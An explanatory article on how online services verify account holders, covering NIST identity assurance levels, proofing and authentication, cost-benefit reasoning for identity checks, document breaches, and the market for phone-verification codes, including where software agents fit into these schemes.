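# How online services verify who holds an account, and where software agents can hold one

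## What an account proves about who holds it

An online account is a record that a service keeps about one user, along with a way for that user to get back into it, such as a password, a phone that receives codes or a cryptographic key. Email providers, shops, banks and government agencies all use accounts, but they differ greatly in what they find out about a user before opening one. A discussion forum may ask only for an unused username, while the law requires a bank to establish the person's identity.

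Much of the vocabulary for describing these differences comes from the Digital Identity Guidelines, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes for federal agencies. Other organisations can choose to adopt them. The current edition dates from July 2025.

The differences matter more now that software can use accounts too. An agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that acts through websites and other tools. It can fill in a sign-up form and log in later with the password. Whether the service can detect that the user is software depends on what it checks.

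### Four questions a service may ask

1. Uniqueness: is this login different from every other login here?
2. Presence: is a human at the other end right now?
3. Identity: which human is it?
4. Continuity: is the party logging in today the same one as last time?

A service's database can keep each account unique with little extra work. NIST's *Introduction* to the guidelines treats a digital identity as always unique within a service, but allows that one person may have several and that the real person behind any of them may be unknown. Uniqueness therefore applies only to the accounts, and ten unique logins could belong to ten people, one person or one program.

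Continuity is nearly as easy to verify, since the service only has to check a secret it has seen before. Presence and identity are harder, because a service has to interrupt the user with a puzzle or a camera to test for presence, and it needs documents and access to official records to establish identity. Both checks turn away some honest users.

Most services therefore establish only uniqueness and continuity. This is an inference from how accounts work, not a count: a site with passwords cannot function without those two, and a typical forum or shop has little reason to check the others. NIST allows anonymous or pseudonymous accounts wherever a service does not need confidence in a person's real-life identity. Grassi, Garcia and Fenton (2017) quoted the *New Yorker* cartoon caption "On the internet, nobody knows you're a dog" in that year's edition of the guidelines, and added that for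 some low-risk services being a dog is just fine. Anonymity is less acceptable where someone must answer for the consequences, and the 2025 edition gives the example of changing the rate at which a dam releases water.

Answering one question does little to answer the others. A puzzle that only humans could solve would show that a human was present, but not which human. A bank may know exactly who its customer is without knowing whether the customer or a program is making a transfer.

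### Proofing, authentication and authorisation

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) defines identity proofing as establishing, to some degree of assurance, or justified confidence, a relationship between someone using an online service and a real-life person. A service usually does this once, when it opens the account.

Authentication happens at every login. The authentication volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) describes it as establishing that whoever is trying to log in controls the secrets tied to the account. This gives the service reasonable assurance that today's visitor is the same as the previous one.

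Authorisation is the decision about what the visitor may do, which NIST's *Glossary* describes as typically automated. A hospital's patient website uses all three. The hospital inspects a patient's driving licence when she registers (proofing), asks for her password each time she returns (authentication), and lets her read her own test results but nobody else's (authorisation).

Proofing and authentication vary independently, so in 2017 Grassi and colleagues replaced a single scale of assurance with separate levels for each. A service for whistleblowers could require a hardware key at every login without ever learning a user's name. The opposite combination is more worrying. If a service examines a passport but then protects the account with a weak password, anyone who learns the password will be treated as the passport holder, so the passport check does not show who is using the account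 a year later.

Strong authentication does not fully close this gap either. NIST designed its three authentication levels to resist credential theft, and excludes cases where the account's owner shares credentials on purpose. Owners are responsible for not sharing them, but in most cases very few technical controls can detect or prevent it. NIST is discussing sharing in general, but the same limits apply when a person gives a password to a software agent. The highest level requires a key that cannot be copied off its device and a deliberate act by the user, such as pressing a button. This makes a login harder to share, but it only checks the user at the moment of logging in.

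### One applicant, step by step

Temoshok and colleagues divide proofing into resolution, validation and verification. Suppose Ana Ruiz applies from home for an account with a state benefits agency. The agency has assessed its risks and chosen IAL2, the middle of NIST's three identity assurance levels. She offers a physical driving licence and a bank account as evidence.

Resolution means working out which person she claims to be. The agency collects her name, date of birth, an address and at least one government identifier, such as her licence number. It asks only for what it needs to distinguish her from every other Ana Ruiz in the population it serves.

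Validation means checking that the evidence is genuine and the details are correct. Software scans the licence for physical security features. The agency compares her details with an authoritative source, such as the state motor vehicle department's records, or with a regulated source that draws on such records. It also has to check that she does not appear in death records.

The steps so far concern a woman called Ana Ruiz, but only verification connects her to the person applying. The agency might compare a live image of the applicant's face with the portrait on the licence, then send a small payment to the bank account and ask her to report the amount. Questions about her personal history do not count, because NIST bars knowledge questions for verification.

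If all three steps succeed, the agency enrols her. It sends a notice to an address it has validated, preferably a postal one, so that the real Ana Ruiz hears about the account if someone else opened it. It then ties a password, key or device to the account. After that, the agency relies on authentication alone to link whoever signs in to the person it enrolled.

The steps catch different frauds. Validation should catch an invented person, because the official records will contain no match. A thief with Ruiz's real licence would pass validation, because the licence is genuine and the details are right, so only verification can stop the thief. An attacker can get past every step by deceiving a real person into completing the process, a form of social engineering that Temoshok and colleagues list among the threats. The agency would then have proofed the real person but given the account to the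 attacker.

### The levels of proofing

The levels depend on how strong the evidence is, which Temoshok and colleagues grade as fair, strong or superior. Fair evidence, such as a bank account, a phone account or a student card, comes from an issuer that followed formal procedures to confirm the person's identity. Strong evidence, such as a physical driving licence, must also carry a facial image or other biometric, and its issuer must be under regular public or regulatory oversight. Superior evidence, such as a passport with a chip or a mobile driving licence, must also carry a digital signature that the service can check cryptographically, and its issuer must have dealt with the person in an attended session.

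| Level | Evidence the applicant must supply | What ties the applicant to the evidence | Attacks the level should limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identity proofing | None | Nothing | None specified |
| IAL1 | One piece: fair, strong or superior. A fair piece must allow digital validation or carry a portrait or other biometric | A returned code or payment amount, a login to a related account, or a face comparison | High-volume attacks such as automated enrolment; synthetic (invented) identities; use of compromised personal data |
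| IAL2 | One fair and one strong piece, or two strong, or one superior | Stricter versions of the same methods; remote applicants must show ownership of every piece | Scaled and targeted attacks; basic forgery; stolen evidence; social engineering |
| IAL3 | As for IAL2, plus a biometric sample that the provider keeps | A face or other biometric comparison in an on-site session with trained staff, in the room or by video at a controlled kiosk | More sophisticated attacks; advanced forgery and social engineering; theft; repudiation (falsely denying one's own actions) |

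A code sent to an email address or phone at sign-up normally leaves an account in the top row, because it links the account to an address or number that the service has not linked to a person. The same code, sent by text, can form part of an IAL1 check if the service has first validated the phone account as evidence and confirmed the applicant's details, including a government identifier, against official or similarly reliable records.

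IAL1 is therefore a real barrier, and NIST already intends it to limit automated enrolment, in which scripts open accounts in bulk. The guidelines give the example of bots that submit benefit claims using stolen data. Each account requires a real person's details and some proof of control over that person's evidence, so an operator who wants a thousand accounts needs a thousand of each. IAL1 offers much less protection against someone who wants a single account. The table also lists only the attacks that the design aims to stop, and does not show how well it stops them.

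It is easy to assume that a higher level also answers the presence question. Often it does not. Face matching is optional at IAL1. At IAL2 a remote applicant can avoid the camera as well, for instance by returning a code that the service posts to a validated home address. Temoshok and colleagues defend the posted code as a reasonable deterrent to high-volume attacks, because it slows attackers down, and concede that relatives and close associates can intercept it. Either route can give a service good grounds for believing that a particular person applied without ever showing that a human was at the keyboard. Only IAL3 puts every applicant in front of trained staff. It asks for no more documents than IAL2 does, and most of its extra assurance comes from the setting. (The guidelines are inconsistent about how many of those documents staff must match to the applicant at IAL3: the detailed rule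 requires the strongest piece, the summary table all of them.)

The meaning of "IAL1" changed between the 2017 and 2025 editions. In the 2017 edition, Grassi and colleagues used it for a service that did not have to link the applicant to a real-life identity and treated everything the applicant entered as self-asserted. The 2025 edition calls that "no identity proofing" and uses IAL1 for a new level. An "IAL1" account in a contract or study from 2019 therefore belongs in the top row of the table.

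### Software has no place in the scheme

All of these levels describe confidence about a human being. Temoshok and colleagues restrict "person" to natural persons, which excludes organisations and things as well as software. Their definition of "subject", the party whose identity is in question, first gives a general list that includes devices, software and services, but then states that in these guidelines a subject is a natural person. NIST likewise defines a login as the start of an authenticated session between a person and a system.

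An agent therefore cannot reach IAL1, even if it behaves well and openly identifies itself as an agent. Under the scheme, it can only be a person's tool or an impostor. The guidelines treat software as a threat in the form of bots and forged video. They set no controls for AI as a separate category, but they address specific attacks that AI tools might scale up.

NIST left this gap knowingly. The guidelines do not explicitly address authentication between machines or access to a service's programming interfaces on a person's behalf. According to its *Change Log*, NIST gave the guidelines their present title in 2017 partly to leave room for device and machine identity in later revisions, but the changes listed for 2025 include neither. Hilbig and Kupris (2024) also regard the guidelines as focused on users, and proposed extensions to cover devices on company networks.

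NIST has since begun separate work on agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from February 2026, proposed a project on telling agents from humans and linking each agent to a specific user who remains accountable. The proposal covered only agents inside enterprises. It left external agents from untrusted sources, which are mostly what a public website faces, for possible later work. The project was still collecting comments in November 2026.

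### Three situations, and what "holding" means in each

NIST defines an authenticator as something that the subscriber, the person enrolled in the account, possesses and controls. The definition assumes that whoever the record names also controls the password or key. This is usually true for people, but with agents, the record can name one party while another controls the password or key. There are three situations to distinguish.

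A delegated agent uses an account held by an identified person or company, with the holder's permission. (A company needs humans to act for it here, since NIST's definition of "person" excludes organisations.) The holder can withdraw the permission, and the service knows whom to contact when something goes wrong. If the agent has its own credential, the service can distinguish the agent's actions from the holder's in the logs. If the holder shared a password, every action looks like the holder's, and a successful login proves only that the password was correct.

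An undeclared agent with a person behind it uses an account that the service believes a person runs. The person behind the agent opened or obtained the account and directs the agent, but the service has usually checked nothing beyond an email address or phone number. That person holds the account in practice, because they control the password and can stop the agent. The service can suspend the account but cannot reach the holder. This case overlaps with delegation when an identified customer gives an agent her password without telling the service. She considers the agent her delegate, but she has not declared it. Her case is easier to put right because the service has her name.

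An agent has no person in charge if nobody directs it and nobody would answer for it. It might have opened an account during a task that people stopped supervising, or kept using one after its owner lost interest or died. Such an agent holds the account only in the sense that it controls the password or key. Whether the law could recognise software as a holder in any fuller sense is a separate question. A service that checks only uniqueness and continuity would accept that control and could not tell the account from any other. An account proofed at IAL1 or above would have to be in the name of a former owner, a victim of identity theft or, if the checks had failed, an invented person.

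The difference also matters when an account should be closed. Temoshok and colleagues list a request from the subscriber and official notice of the subscriber's death among the events that require a provider to suspend or terminate an account. The provider is unlikely to receive either for an account that has no person in charge and no name on file. It must then rely on what it can observe, such as a broken rule, a sign of compromise or long inactivity. An agent that logs in every day and follows the rules gives the provider none of these reasons to close the account.

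## Deciding how much identity to ask for

A service has to decide how much it needs to know about its users before it can choose a way to check them. Asking for too little lets in people and programs that do damage, while asking for too much drives away honest users and leaves the service holding copies of the passports of those who stay. NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management*, the part of the guidelines that deals with this choice, sets out a five-step process for weighing both risks, which federal agencies must follow for every online service they run. This section uses the example of an invented marketplace where strangers sell second-hand goods to each other and the site pays out the proceeds.

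### Rating the harm

The first step is to describe the service, the groups who use it and everyone a failure could affect. The marketplace has visitors who only browse, buyers, sellers who receive payouts, and staff who can open customer records. It has to assess each group separately because each can do different things. NIST also counts people who never use the service among those affected, such as the neighbours of a power plant that an intruder could control online. For the marketplace, these people would include someone whose stolen card is used to buy a bicycle.

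The second step is to list what could go wrong and rate each risk. A false seller could take money for goods that do not exist, a false buyer could pay with a stolen card, and someone with a thousand accounts could post fake reviews or claim the new-customer voucher a thousand times. Automation makes small harms easy to repeat, but it is not a harm in itself, since an agent that buys a bicycle for its owner does nothing that the owner could not do.

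NIST's process only partly fits this last problem. Temoshok and colleagues describe a proofing failure mainly as an impostor using a legitimate user's identity, but many automated accounts impersonate nobody. NIST does recommend considering scale, including the number of people affected. A service worried about agents should probably rate the harm a thousand accounts could do together as well as the harm from one.

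The ratings are low (a limited adverse effect), moderate (serious) and high (severe or catastrophic). An organisation must apply them to at least five kinds of harm: damage to its mission, damage to trust or reputation, unauthorised access to information, financial loss, and danger to life, health or the environment. It then combines the results into one rating for each user group, using either the highest rating or a weighted average. If one harm is rated moderate and the other four low, taking the highest gives "moderate", while a weighted average may well give "low". NIST allows either method, provided the organisation documents its choice and applies it consistently.

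### Picking a level, adjusting it and writing it down

In the third step, the service first decides whether to verify users' identities at all. It can skip proofing if it needs no personal information to carry out its transactions, or if accepting whatever users type in would do little harm. Otherwise, a low rating leads to IAL1, moderate to IAL2 and high to IAL3.

Temoshok and colleagues also describe typical users at each level. IAL1 suits accounts that cannot be used directly for fraud and cannot receive payments until someone completes an offline or manual process. IAL2 suits accounts whose holders can change where money goes. IAL3 is for administrators and others with access to large sets of sensitive records. On that basis, the marketplace would not ask people who browse to prove their identity, and probably would not ask buyers either. Sellers would need IAL2, and staff with access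 to the whole customer database would need IAL3.

These are only starting points. In the fourth step, the organisation examines how the chosen checks would affect privacy, whether they would shut people out, and whether they would stop the attacks it faces. It may then raise or lower the level, replace a required check with another safeguard, which NIST calls a compensating control, or add a supplemental one. The marketplace might accept weaker documents from sellers who have no driving licence or passport, and compensate by holding their first payouts until the buyers confirm delivery.

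The organisation records all this in a Digital Identity Acceptance Statement, which lists the original ratings and levels, any change of level with the reason for it, every substitute or added safeguard, and the remaining risk. Cost is not a formal input to the process, but an organisation that weakens a level or a check to save money has to record that reason, so an auditor can distinguish these cases from ones where a check is weak because the threat is small.

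The fifth step is to measure the results and revise. The recommended measures include the share of people who fail, the share who give up, suspected fraud, and how long complaints take to resolve.

### When a check pays for itself

NIST's ratings rank harms but don't give them a dollar value, so a commercial service will usually calculate the costs separately. Suppose 100,000 people apply to the marketplace and 5,000 of them are abusive. A document check costs $1.50 per applicant. Each of the 95,000 genuine applicants is worth $10 to the service, and 20% of them give up when they see the check.

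The checks cost $150,000, and the service also loses 19,000 genuine customers worth a combined $190,000, so the total cost is $340,000. If each of the 5,000 abusive accounts costs the service $20, together they cost $100,000, and even a perfect check is not worth buying. If each costs $200, together they cost $1 million, and the check pays for itself once it stops more than 34% of them.

In general, a check pays when

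s × A × h > N × c + d × (N − A) × v

where N is the number of applicants, A the number who are abusive, h the harm each of those does and s the share the check stops. On the other side, c is the price of a check, d the share of genuine applicants who give up and v what each is worth. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Total cost | Harm per abusive account at which a perfect check breaks even | Share it must stop if each does $200 of harm |
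|---|---|---|---|
| None | $340,000 | $68 | 34% |
| The check costs 50 cents | $240,000 | $48 | 24% |
| The check costs $3 | $490,000 | $98 | 49% |
| A third of genuine applicants give up | $467,000 | $93 | 47% |
| Only 1,000 applicants are abusive | $348,000 | $348 | Cannot pay |
| The service checks only the 20,000 who want payouts, including all 5,000 abusive ones | $60,000 | $12 | 6% |

Whether the check saves money depends less on its price than on how common abuse is and whom the service checks. With 1,000 abusive applicants instead of 5,000, the same check costs more than the harm it prevents, even if each abusive account does $200 of harm. If the service waits to check people until they ask for a payout, the check can save money even at $20 of harm per account, as long as it stops more than 60% of the abusive accounts. This assumes that abusers need payouts to do harm, which is true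 of fake sellers but not of people who post fake reviews.

The calculation is crude in other ways. It includes the cost of applicants who give up, but if they leave before the paid stage, the total falls to $311,500. It also counts all abusive accounts as equally harmful. A check that turned away casual abusers but let professionals through could stop a third of the abusive accounts while preventing far less than a third of the harm.

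### Measured prices and abandonment

The $1.50 is realistic, since the payments company Stripe lists that price for matching an identity document to a selfie in *The easiest way to verify identities*. Stripe charges 50 cents to look up a US social security number. Login.gov, the US government's shared login service, charged agencies $3 per user in the year it verified their identity and $1 in other years, according to Biometric Update. It cut its prices in July 2026, according to its notice to agencies, *Lower pricing effective in July*.

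Checks that establish only age can be much cheaper. The *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) from Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, estimated that a sample of services paid outside suppliers a median of about £0.06 per age check, with every service's average below £0.30. Many of those checks estimate age from a face without establishing who the person is, so the figures give the marketplace a lower bound and don't replace its $1.50 figure.

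Good figures for abandonment are harder to find. NIST recommends measuring it but sets no benchmark, and its measure counts both impostors and genuine applicants who give up. The closest large measurement comes from Ofcom, which found that estimated daily visitors to about 21,000 pornography sites fell by roughly a third after the UK made age checks compulsory.

That third can't be read as an abandonment rate, because it includes children, whom the checks were meant to keep out, and people who had hidden their location before visiting. Both groups inflate the figure, while the inclusion of some sites with no checks lowers it. People are also unusually reluctant to identify themselves when the subject is pornography. The figure makes a 20% loss believable for a sensitive service, but a bank or marketplace would have to measure its own loss. Ofcom concluded that direct costs were not prohibitive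 for the services it studied, and that lost visitors had reduced revenue at many pornography sites. Similarly, in the example, the service loses more money to departing customers than it pays the supplier of the check.

### Harm that falls on other people

Now suppose that each false seller does $200 of harm. The marketplace loses $20 of that in staff time and refunds, and buyers lose the other $180. A check that stopped half of the false sellers would cost $340,000 and prevent $500,000 of harm, so it would be worthwhile overall. But the marketplace would save only $50,000, leaving it $290,000 worse off. It will decline the check unless something makes it count the buyers' losses.

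Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an externality. It helps explain why weak checks are common even where operators know that stronger ones work. NIST's guidelines partly correct for it by requiring agencies to consider outsiders, but they don't require this of private companies.

The best-documented case concerns advertising on Facebook and Instagram. A Reuters investigation carried by Carrier Management (2025) drew on internal documents from Meta, which owns both. Most advertisers needed only a user account, which they could open with an email address or phone number. Meta's staff estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost roughly $2 billion, and that blocking unverified ones could reduce total revenue by up to 4.8%, or $7.9 billion based on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. A company that verified advertisers for Google had quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser.

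Some of the lost customers would have been the scammers. Horwitz and Tham, also reporting for Reuters, wrote that ads with clear signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year, according to a Meta document. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* compared the $1 billion that Meta expected to pay in fines with the $3.5 billion that high-risk ads brought in every six months. An abusive account costs the operator $20 in the marketplace example, but an abusive advertiser may be profitable. If so, even a free check can lose the operator money.

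Taiwan made verification worthwhile for Meta by threatening to fine it $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's profit there, and the company complied. A later section covers national laws like this one, which take the choice away from the operator. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that required it. A check that stopped 29% of the marketplace's abusive accounts would pay for itself only if each abusive account did at least about $235 of harm. Taiwan's digital ministry reported much larger falls, of 96% for investment scams and 94% for impersonation, but it had also introduced its own scanning system and a reporting portal.

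Blocking the ads in Taiwan moved part of the harm to other countries, where Meta's systems then showed those ads more often. Meta recovered much of the lost revenue this way. A regulator that counted only Taiwanese victims would therefore overstate how much harm the check prevented.

Meta disputes this account of its motives. Its spokesperson told Reuters that verification is "not a silver bullet", that the supplier's process took too long, and that user reports of scams had halved in a year. The outside-harm argument explains why an operator might choose weak checks, but it doesn't predict that every operator will. Google, for example, began moving to universal verification in 2020, and by 2025 it said it had verified more than 90% of its advertisers.

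### The case against asking for more

A check that is too strong can also harm people outside the service, including those who cannot or will not identify themselves and those whose documents leak. The service counts the customers it loses, but it may not count these harms.

Some people deterred by identity checks have lawful reasons to stay anonymous. Ofcom attributes part of the fall in visits to pornography sites to reluctance to share personal data. It cites a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child-protection charity, in which 47% of adults said they were watching less pornography since the checks began. Whether or not that result is welcome, the law was aimed at children. On a forum about illness or violent partners, a check might deter the people who most need the forum.

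Others have no suitable document. Even Germany, which makes identity documents compulsory, requires them only from the age of 16, according to *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026). People who have the right document can still be rejected. In preliminary US government tests, one commercial product rejected more than half of genuine people, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024). NIST requires agencies to provide routes for people of all abilities and means, and suggests appointments at a post office or at home. These routes cost more per person, so a service that looks only at its average cost will be tempted to leave them out.

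The strongest objection to asking for identity documents, given recent events, is that stored documents get stolen. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) reported that an intruder had compromised 5CA, a company that handled customer support for the chat service. About 70,000 users may have had photos of government identity documents exposed. SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach* noted that the hackers claimed to have more than 2 million photos. 5CA had used the documents to review appeals about users' ages, so the people exposed were mainly those who had to dispute a decision. Even a service that plans its main check carefully can accumulate identity documents through its appeals process.

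A user can change a stolen password, but not a date of birth or a face. *Identity Verification* (Cruz Cain, 2026), testimony for the US Government Accountability Office, lists lost money, lost time and emotional distress among the harms to victims. The office urges agencies to assume that criminals already have people's identity information. Each breach therefore also weakens later checks that rely on such information.

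### How far better design answers it

Depending on how it checks, a service that needs one fact about a person can avoid collecting the rest. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* observes that a company inspecting a document to establish age usually sees far more than it needs. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), a study of age checks on adult sites in Europe, found widespread weaknesses in existing systems and recommended separating the job of checking a person from the job of granting access. A national identity system would check the person without learning which site they wanted to visit, and the site would receive only confirmation of age, in a form that nobody could link back to the person. A breach of either would then reveal much less. Most of the services Ofcom studied did not yet use reusable credentials of any kind, and credentials that hide the holder's name have their own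 problems, which a later section discusses.

A simpler approach is to delete identity documents. Stripe's *Before going live* advises businesses to store only a reference to each check and to retrieve sensitive details when they need them. This keeps passports off the business's own computers, but the supplier may still hold them, and in Discord's case the intruder compromised a supplier. The supplier therefore has to delete its copy once the check is complete. Fortune (2026) reported that in a later Discord test with another supplier, submitted information could be kept for up to seven days. That leaves far less to steal than an archive would, though an appeal or a fraud investigation may need the evidence for longer.

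Neither measure removes the conflict between anonymity and accountability. An unlinkable proof of age is enough for a site that has to keep children out, but it does not help anyone find a fraudulent seller when a buyer wants a refund. A banned seller whose name was never verified can also return under a new email address, as banned advertisers did on Meta's platforms. A marketplace therefore has a good reason to identify sellers before paying them. It has no comparable reason to identify people who only browse, and collecting their documents would put those documents at risk in a breach.

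## Confirming an email address or phone number

If the marketplace doesn't identify its buyers, it will still want a way to reach them. Like most services, it can ask for an email address or phone number, send a short code there, and open the account once someone enters the code.

### What a returned code shows

A returned code shows that someone could read messages sent to that address or number at that moment. The check catches typing errors, makes it harder to sign up with a stranger's address, and gives the service a way to send receipts and password resets.

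A returned code doesn't show who read the message, which might have gone to a shared family phone or an office inbox. It doesn't show that the reader is human either, since an agent with access to its owner's inbox can return an emailed code as easily as the owner can. It also doesn't show that the account holder has only one account, because one person can have several phone numbers and any number of email addresses.

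NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* bars sending login codes by email, and does not count confirming an email address with a code as authentication. It permits login codes by text message but classes them as restricted, and agencies that use them must offer an alternative, partly because some people have no mobile coverage. A login code must have at least six digits, work only once and expire within ten minutes. These rules make a code hard to guess or reuse, but someone else may later get the phone number. NIST therefore recommends checking for warning signs before texting a login code, such as a recent change of SIM (the card that connects a phone to its number) or a move to another carrier.

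### Why phone numbers became the usual limit

Email addresses are too cheap to limit bulk sign-ups. *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues), a set of slides on the underground market of about 2014, lists email accounts at $5 to $8 per thousand. Accounts that had also passed a phone check cost 10 to 100 times as much. A phone number usually came with a SIM card that somebody had to buy, and most people had only one or two numbers. Services came to assume that a phone number is uniquely linked to an individual (Moreno, Matic and colleagues, *Your Code is 0000*, 2023).

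That assumption was already failing in 2014. Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts and obtained a random sample of 300,000 more from Google for *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), the paper behind the slides. They found rampant abuse of free services that provide phone numbers over the internet. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed the study's prices, reports that the price of verified accounts fell by 30–40% while those numbers were in heavy use and recovered after Google penalised sign-ups from the most abused providers.

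Some websites and apps offer shared phone numbers and publish every text sent to them. Moreno and colleagues monitored 29 of these sites and apps for almost a year. They collected nearly 71 million messages to 17,141 numbers, and traced messages to more than 200 popular services. Almost 80% of the messages contained a one-time code, a single-use link or both. If someone uses a shared number for an account to protect her privacy, strangers can read any codes the service later texts her.

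Others sit in SIM farms, banks of equipment that hold thousands of cards. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) describes a raid in which police seized 40,000 SIM cards from a network that rented out numbers from more than 80 countries. Its customers had used the numbers to set up close to 50 million fake accounts. The State Police of Latvia's *Starptautiskā operācijā “SIMcartel” Valsts policija likvidē IT infrastruktūru, kas izmantota tiešsaistes krāpšanās* adds that the numbers worked at more than 160 online services. One account per seized card at each of 160 services would make only 6.4 million accounts. The network must have gone through many more cards than the police found, opened several accounts per service with the same number, or served far more than 160 services, and in any of these cases its customers had no shortage of numbers.

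### The Cambridge price index

Sellers of phone verification advertise openly, so researchers can track their prices. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which records the daily price of a text-message verification for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms, including social networks, banks and ride-hailing apps.

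According to the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology*, the team identified 17 sellers of verifications, ranked them by web traffic and concentrated on the top ten. To enter the index, a seller had to make its prices and stock freely available for automated collection, and its verifications had to be similar in quality to the others'. The index launched in July 2024 with five sellers and later used four at a time, keeping others in reserve. A script collects the price and the number of verifications on offer for each combination of country and platform. The index weights its average prices by stock, so a very low price on a few verifications has little effect.

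The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the period from 25 July 2024 to 27 July 2025. The last column shows those prices multiplied by a thousand, without any bulk discount.

| Country of the phone number | Average price of one code | Price of 1,000 codes |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $4,930 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $3,240 |
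| United States | $0.26 | $260 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $100 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $80 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID to buy them, which a later section covers. The Russian figure is out of date because a new law led sellers to withdraw Russian numbers in September 2025.

Prices also vary by platform. The worldwide average was $0.08 for Meta, Grindr and Shopify, $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.11 for TikTok and LinkedIn, and $0.12 for Amazon. Telegram averaged $0.89 and WhatsApp $1.02. The gap can be wider within one country. Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) gives the price of a US number as about $3 for WhatsApp and $0.08 for X.

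These prices may reflect demand as well as how well each platform defends itself. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-wrote the index, told Reuters that codes for messaging apps may cost more because the apps vet sign-ups more strictly. But his co-author Anton Dek points out that one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, and that sellers recover its cost on the ones in high demand and then profit from the rest. A code for an obscure platform might therefore be cheap because few people want one, even if the platform's checks are good.

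The team also bought verifications to see whether they worked. Attempts to verify US Facebook accounts succeeded only 21% of the time with one big provider and over 90% with another. Dek attributes much of the difference to the type of number. Virtual numbers, which communications companies sell to businesses in bulk, often carry data that reveals their origin, and many platforms now block them. A number on an ordinary carrier's SIM is much harder to tell from a normal customer's. If a buyer paid the US average for every attempt and got no refunds, each success would cost about $1.24 at the first provider's success rate and less than 30 cents at the second's.

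To look for evidence of political use, the researchers examined prices on eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but showed no link to elections on Facebook and Instagram. The researchers argue that Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so an influence campaign needs numbers from the country it is targeting, whereas it can use Facebook accounts registered anywhere. This explanation fits the pattern but is inferred from prices, which would also rise if the two apps tightened their checks before elections. The data also don't show who the buyers were.

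### What the prices leave out

The index records the prices sellers ask for codes and doesn't directly measure how much abuse takes place. Its stock figures count codes for sale, not codes sold. It also covers only sellers who publish their prices. Dek suspects that states often use their own closed systems, which the index would miss.

It also does not show how long the accounts last. Reuters noted that a purchased code does not guarantee that the platform will leave the account open, and WhatsApp said that it also uses "technical and behavioral signals" to screen users. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga, comes closer to measuring this. Each year it buys fake engagement for test posts and checks whether platforms detect and remove it. Its sixth annual evaluation found that such engagement was still widely available. This is evidence that platforms are poor at removing it, though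 the evaluation covers views and comments more than the accounts behind them.

A price also can't be used to tell who or what uses the account. The buyer could be a fraudster, a marketing firm, a software tester or someone who doesn't want to give a dating site her real number. After sign-up, a person or a language model might run the account. The University of Cambridge cites a study that found 1,140 accounts on X using generative AI to hold automated conversations. At the index's average price for X, codes for that many accounts would cost about $114, whether people or language models ran them.

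Newer figures are sparse. The index's site was built to update daily, but Maleki and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still used the averages to July 2025 as their current prices. *Fake engagement* (2026), a study by Surfshark, which sells privacy software, found in August 2026 that a thousand fake views cost $1.40. This suggests that the related market for fake engagement is still cheap, but the figure can't be converted into a price for accounts.

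### A check as a price

A phone check can be useful without identifying anyone, because it can make each new account cost money. This deters only those who would earn less from an account than they pay for it.

Suppose the marketplace's new-customer voucher is worth $2. At the US average, someone who wants a thousand vouchers pays $260 for codes and collects $2,000. At the Japanese average, the codes cost $4,930, so he loses $2,930. The false seller from the previous section takes $200 for a bicycle that doesn't exist, so paying $0.26 or $4.93 for a single code would make little difference to him, and he pays nothing extra if he uses his own phone.

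Bulk abuse usually earns little per account, so even a small charge for each account can discourage it. But a single account may be worth far more than $4.93 to someone planning a particular fraud. Similarly, the owner of one undeclared agent needs only one number and probably has it already, so the check is an obstacle only to people who want to run many accounts. It may become relatively more important for them, because agents make form-filling and other sign-up work cheaper, so the code makes up more of the total cost.

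The relevant price is that of the cheapest number the service will accept. A Japanese marketplace that accepts British numbers can be flooded for $100 per thousand. It must also allow for codes that fail and accounts that it later closes:

price per usable account = p / (w × r)

Here p is the price of a code, w the share of codes that work and r the share of accounts that stay open long enough to be useful. If every US code works but the service closes 95% of the accounts before they can do anything, the price per useful account rises from $0.26 to $5.20, slightly above the Japanese average. Good detection can therefore protect a service as much as expensive SIM cards do, although the index would not reflect this.

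The price is also paid only once. If an account posts fifty fake reviews, a 26-cent code adds about half a cent to each.

### Raising the price, and who else pays

An operator can refuse some types of number. Google's experience in 2014 and the 21% success rate in the Cambridge trials suggest that blocking internet and virtual numbers makes abuse more expensive. Blocking them does much less against SIM farms, whose numbers look ordinary, and it shuts out honest people who use internet and virtual numbers. *The new threat from Russia and China is in your mobile phone* (2026), an investigation by the *i Paper*, reported that thousands of Britons risk having their data harvested by the foreign companies that supply them with temporary numbers for shopping and dating apps. A service that blocks these numbers may protect some users from that risk, but those users lose a way to keep their real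 numbers private.

A newer method confirms a phone number without texting a code. Firerun's *Firebase Phone Number Verification Adds 10 Carriers, Six on Vodafone* (2026) describes a product in which the user taps to consent and the mobile carrier passes the number directly to the app. The app's operator pays roughly 3 to 11 cents per successful check, depending on the country. At the British price of 4.56 cents, the marketplace could confirm 50,000 numbers for $2,280, compared with $75,000 for document checks at $1.50 each. There is no texted code that someone could forward, but the method still confirms only a number, and it works only with participating carriers.

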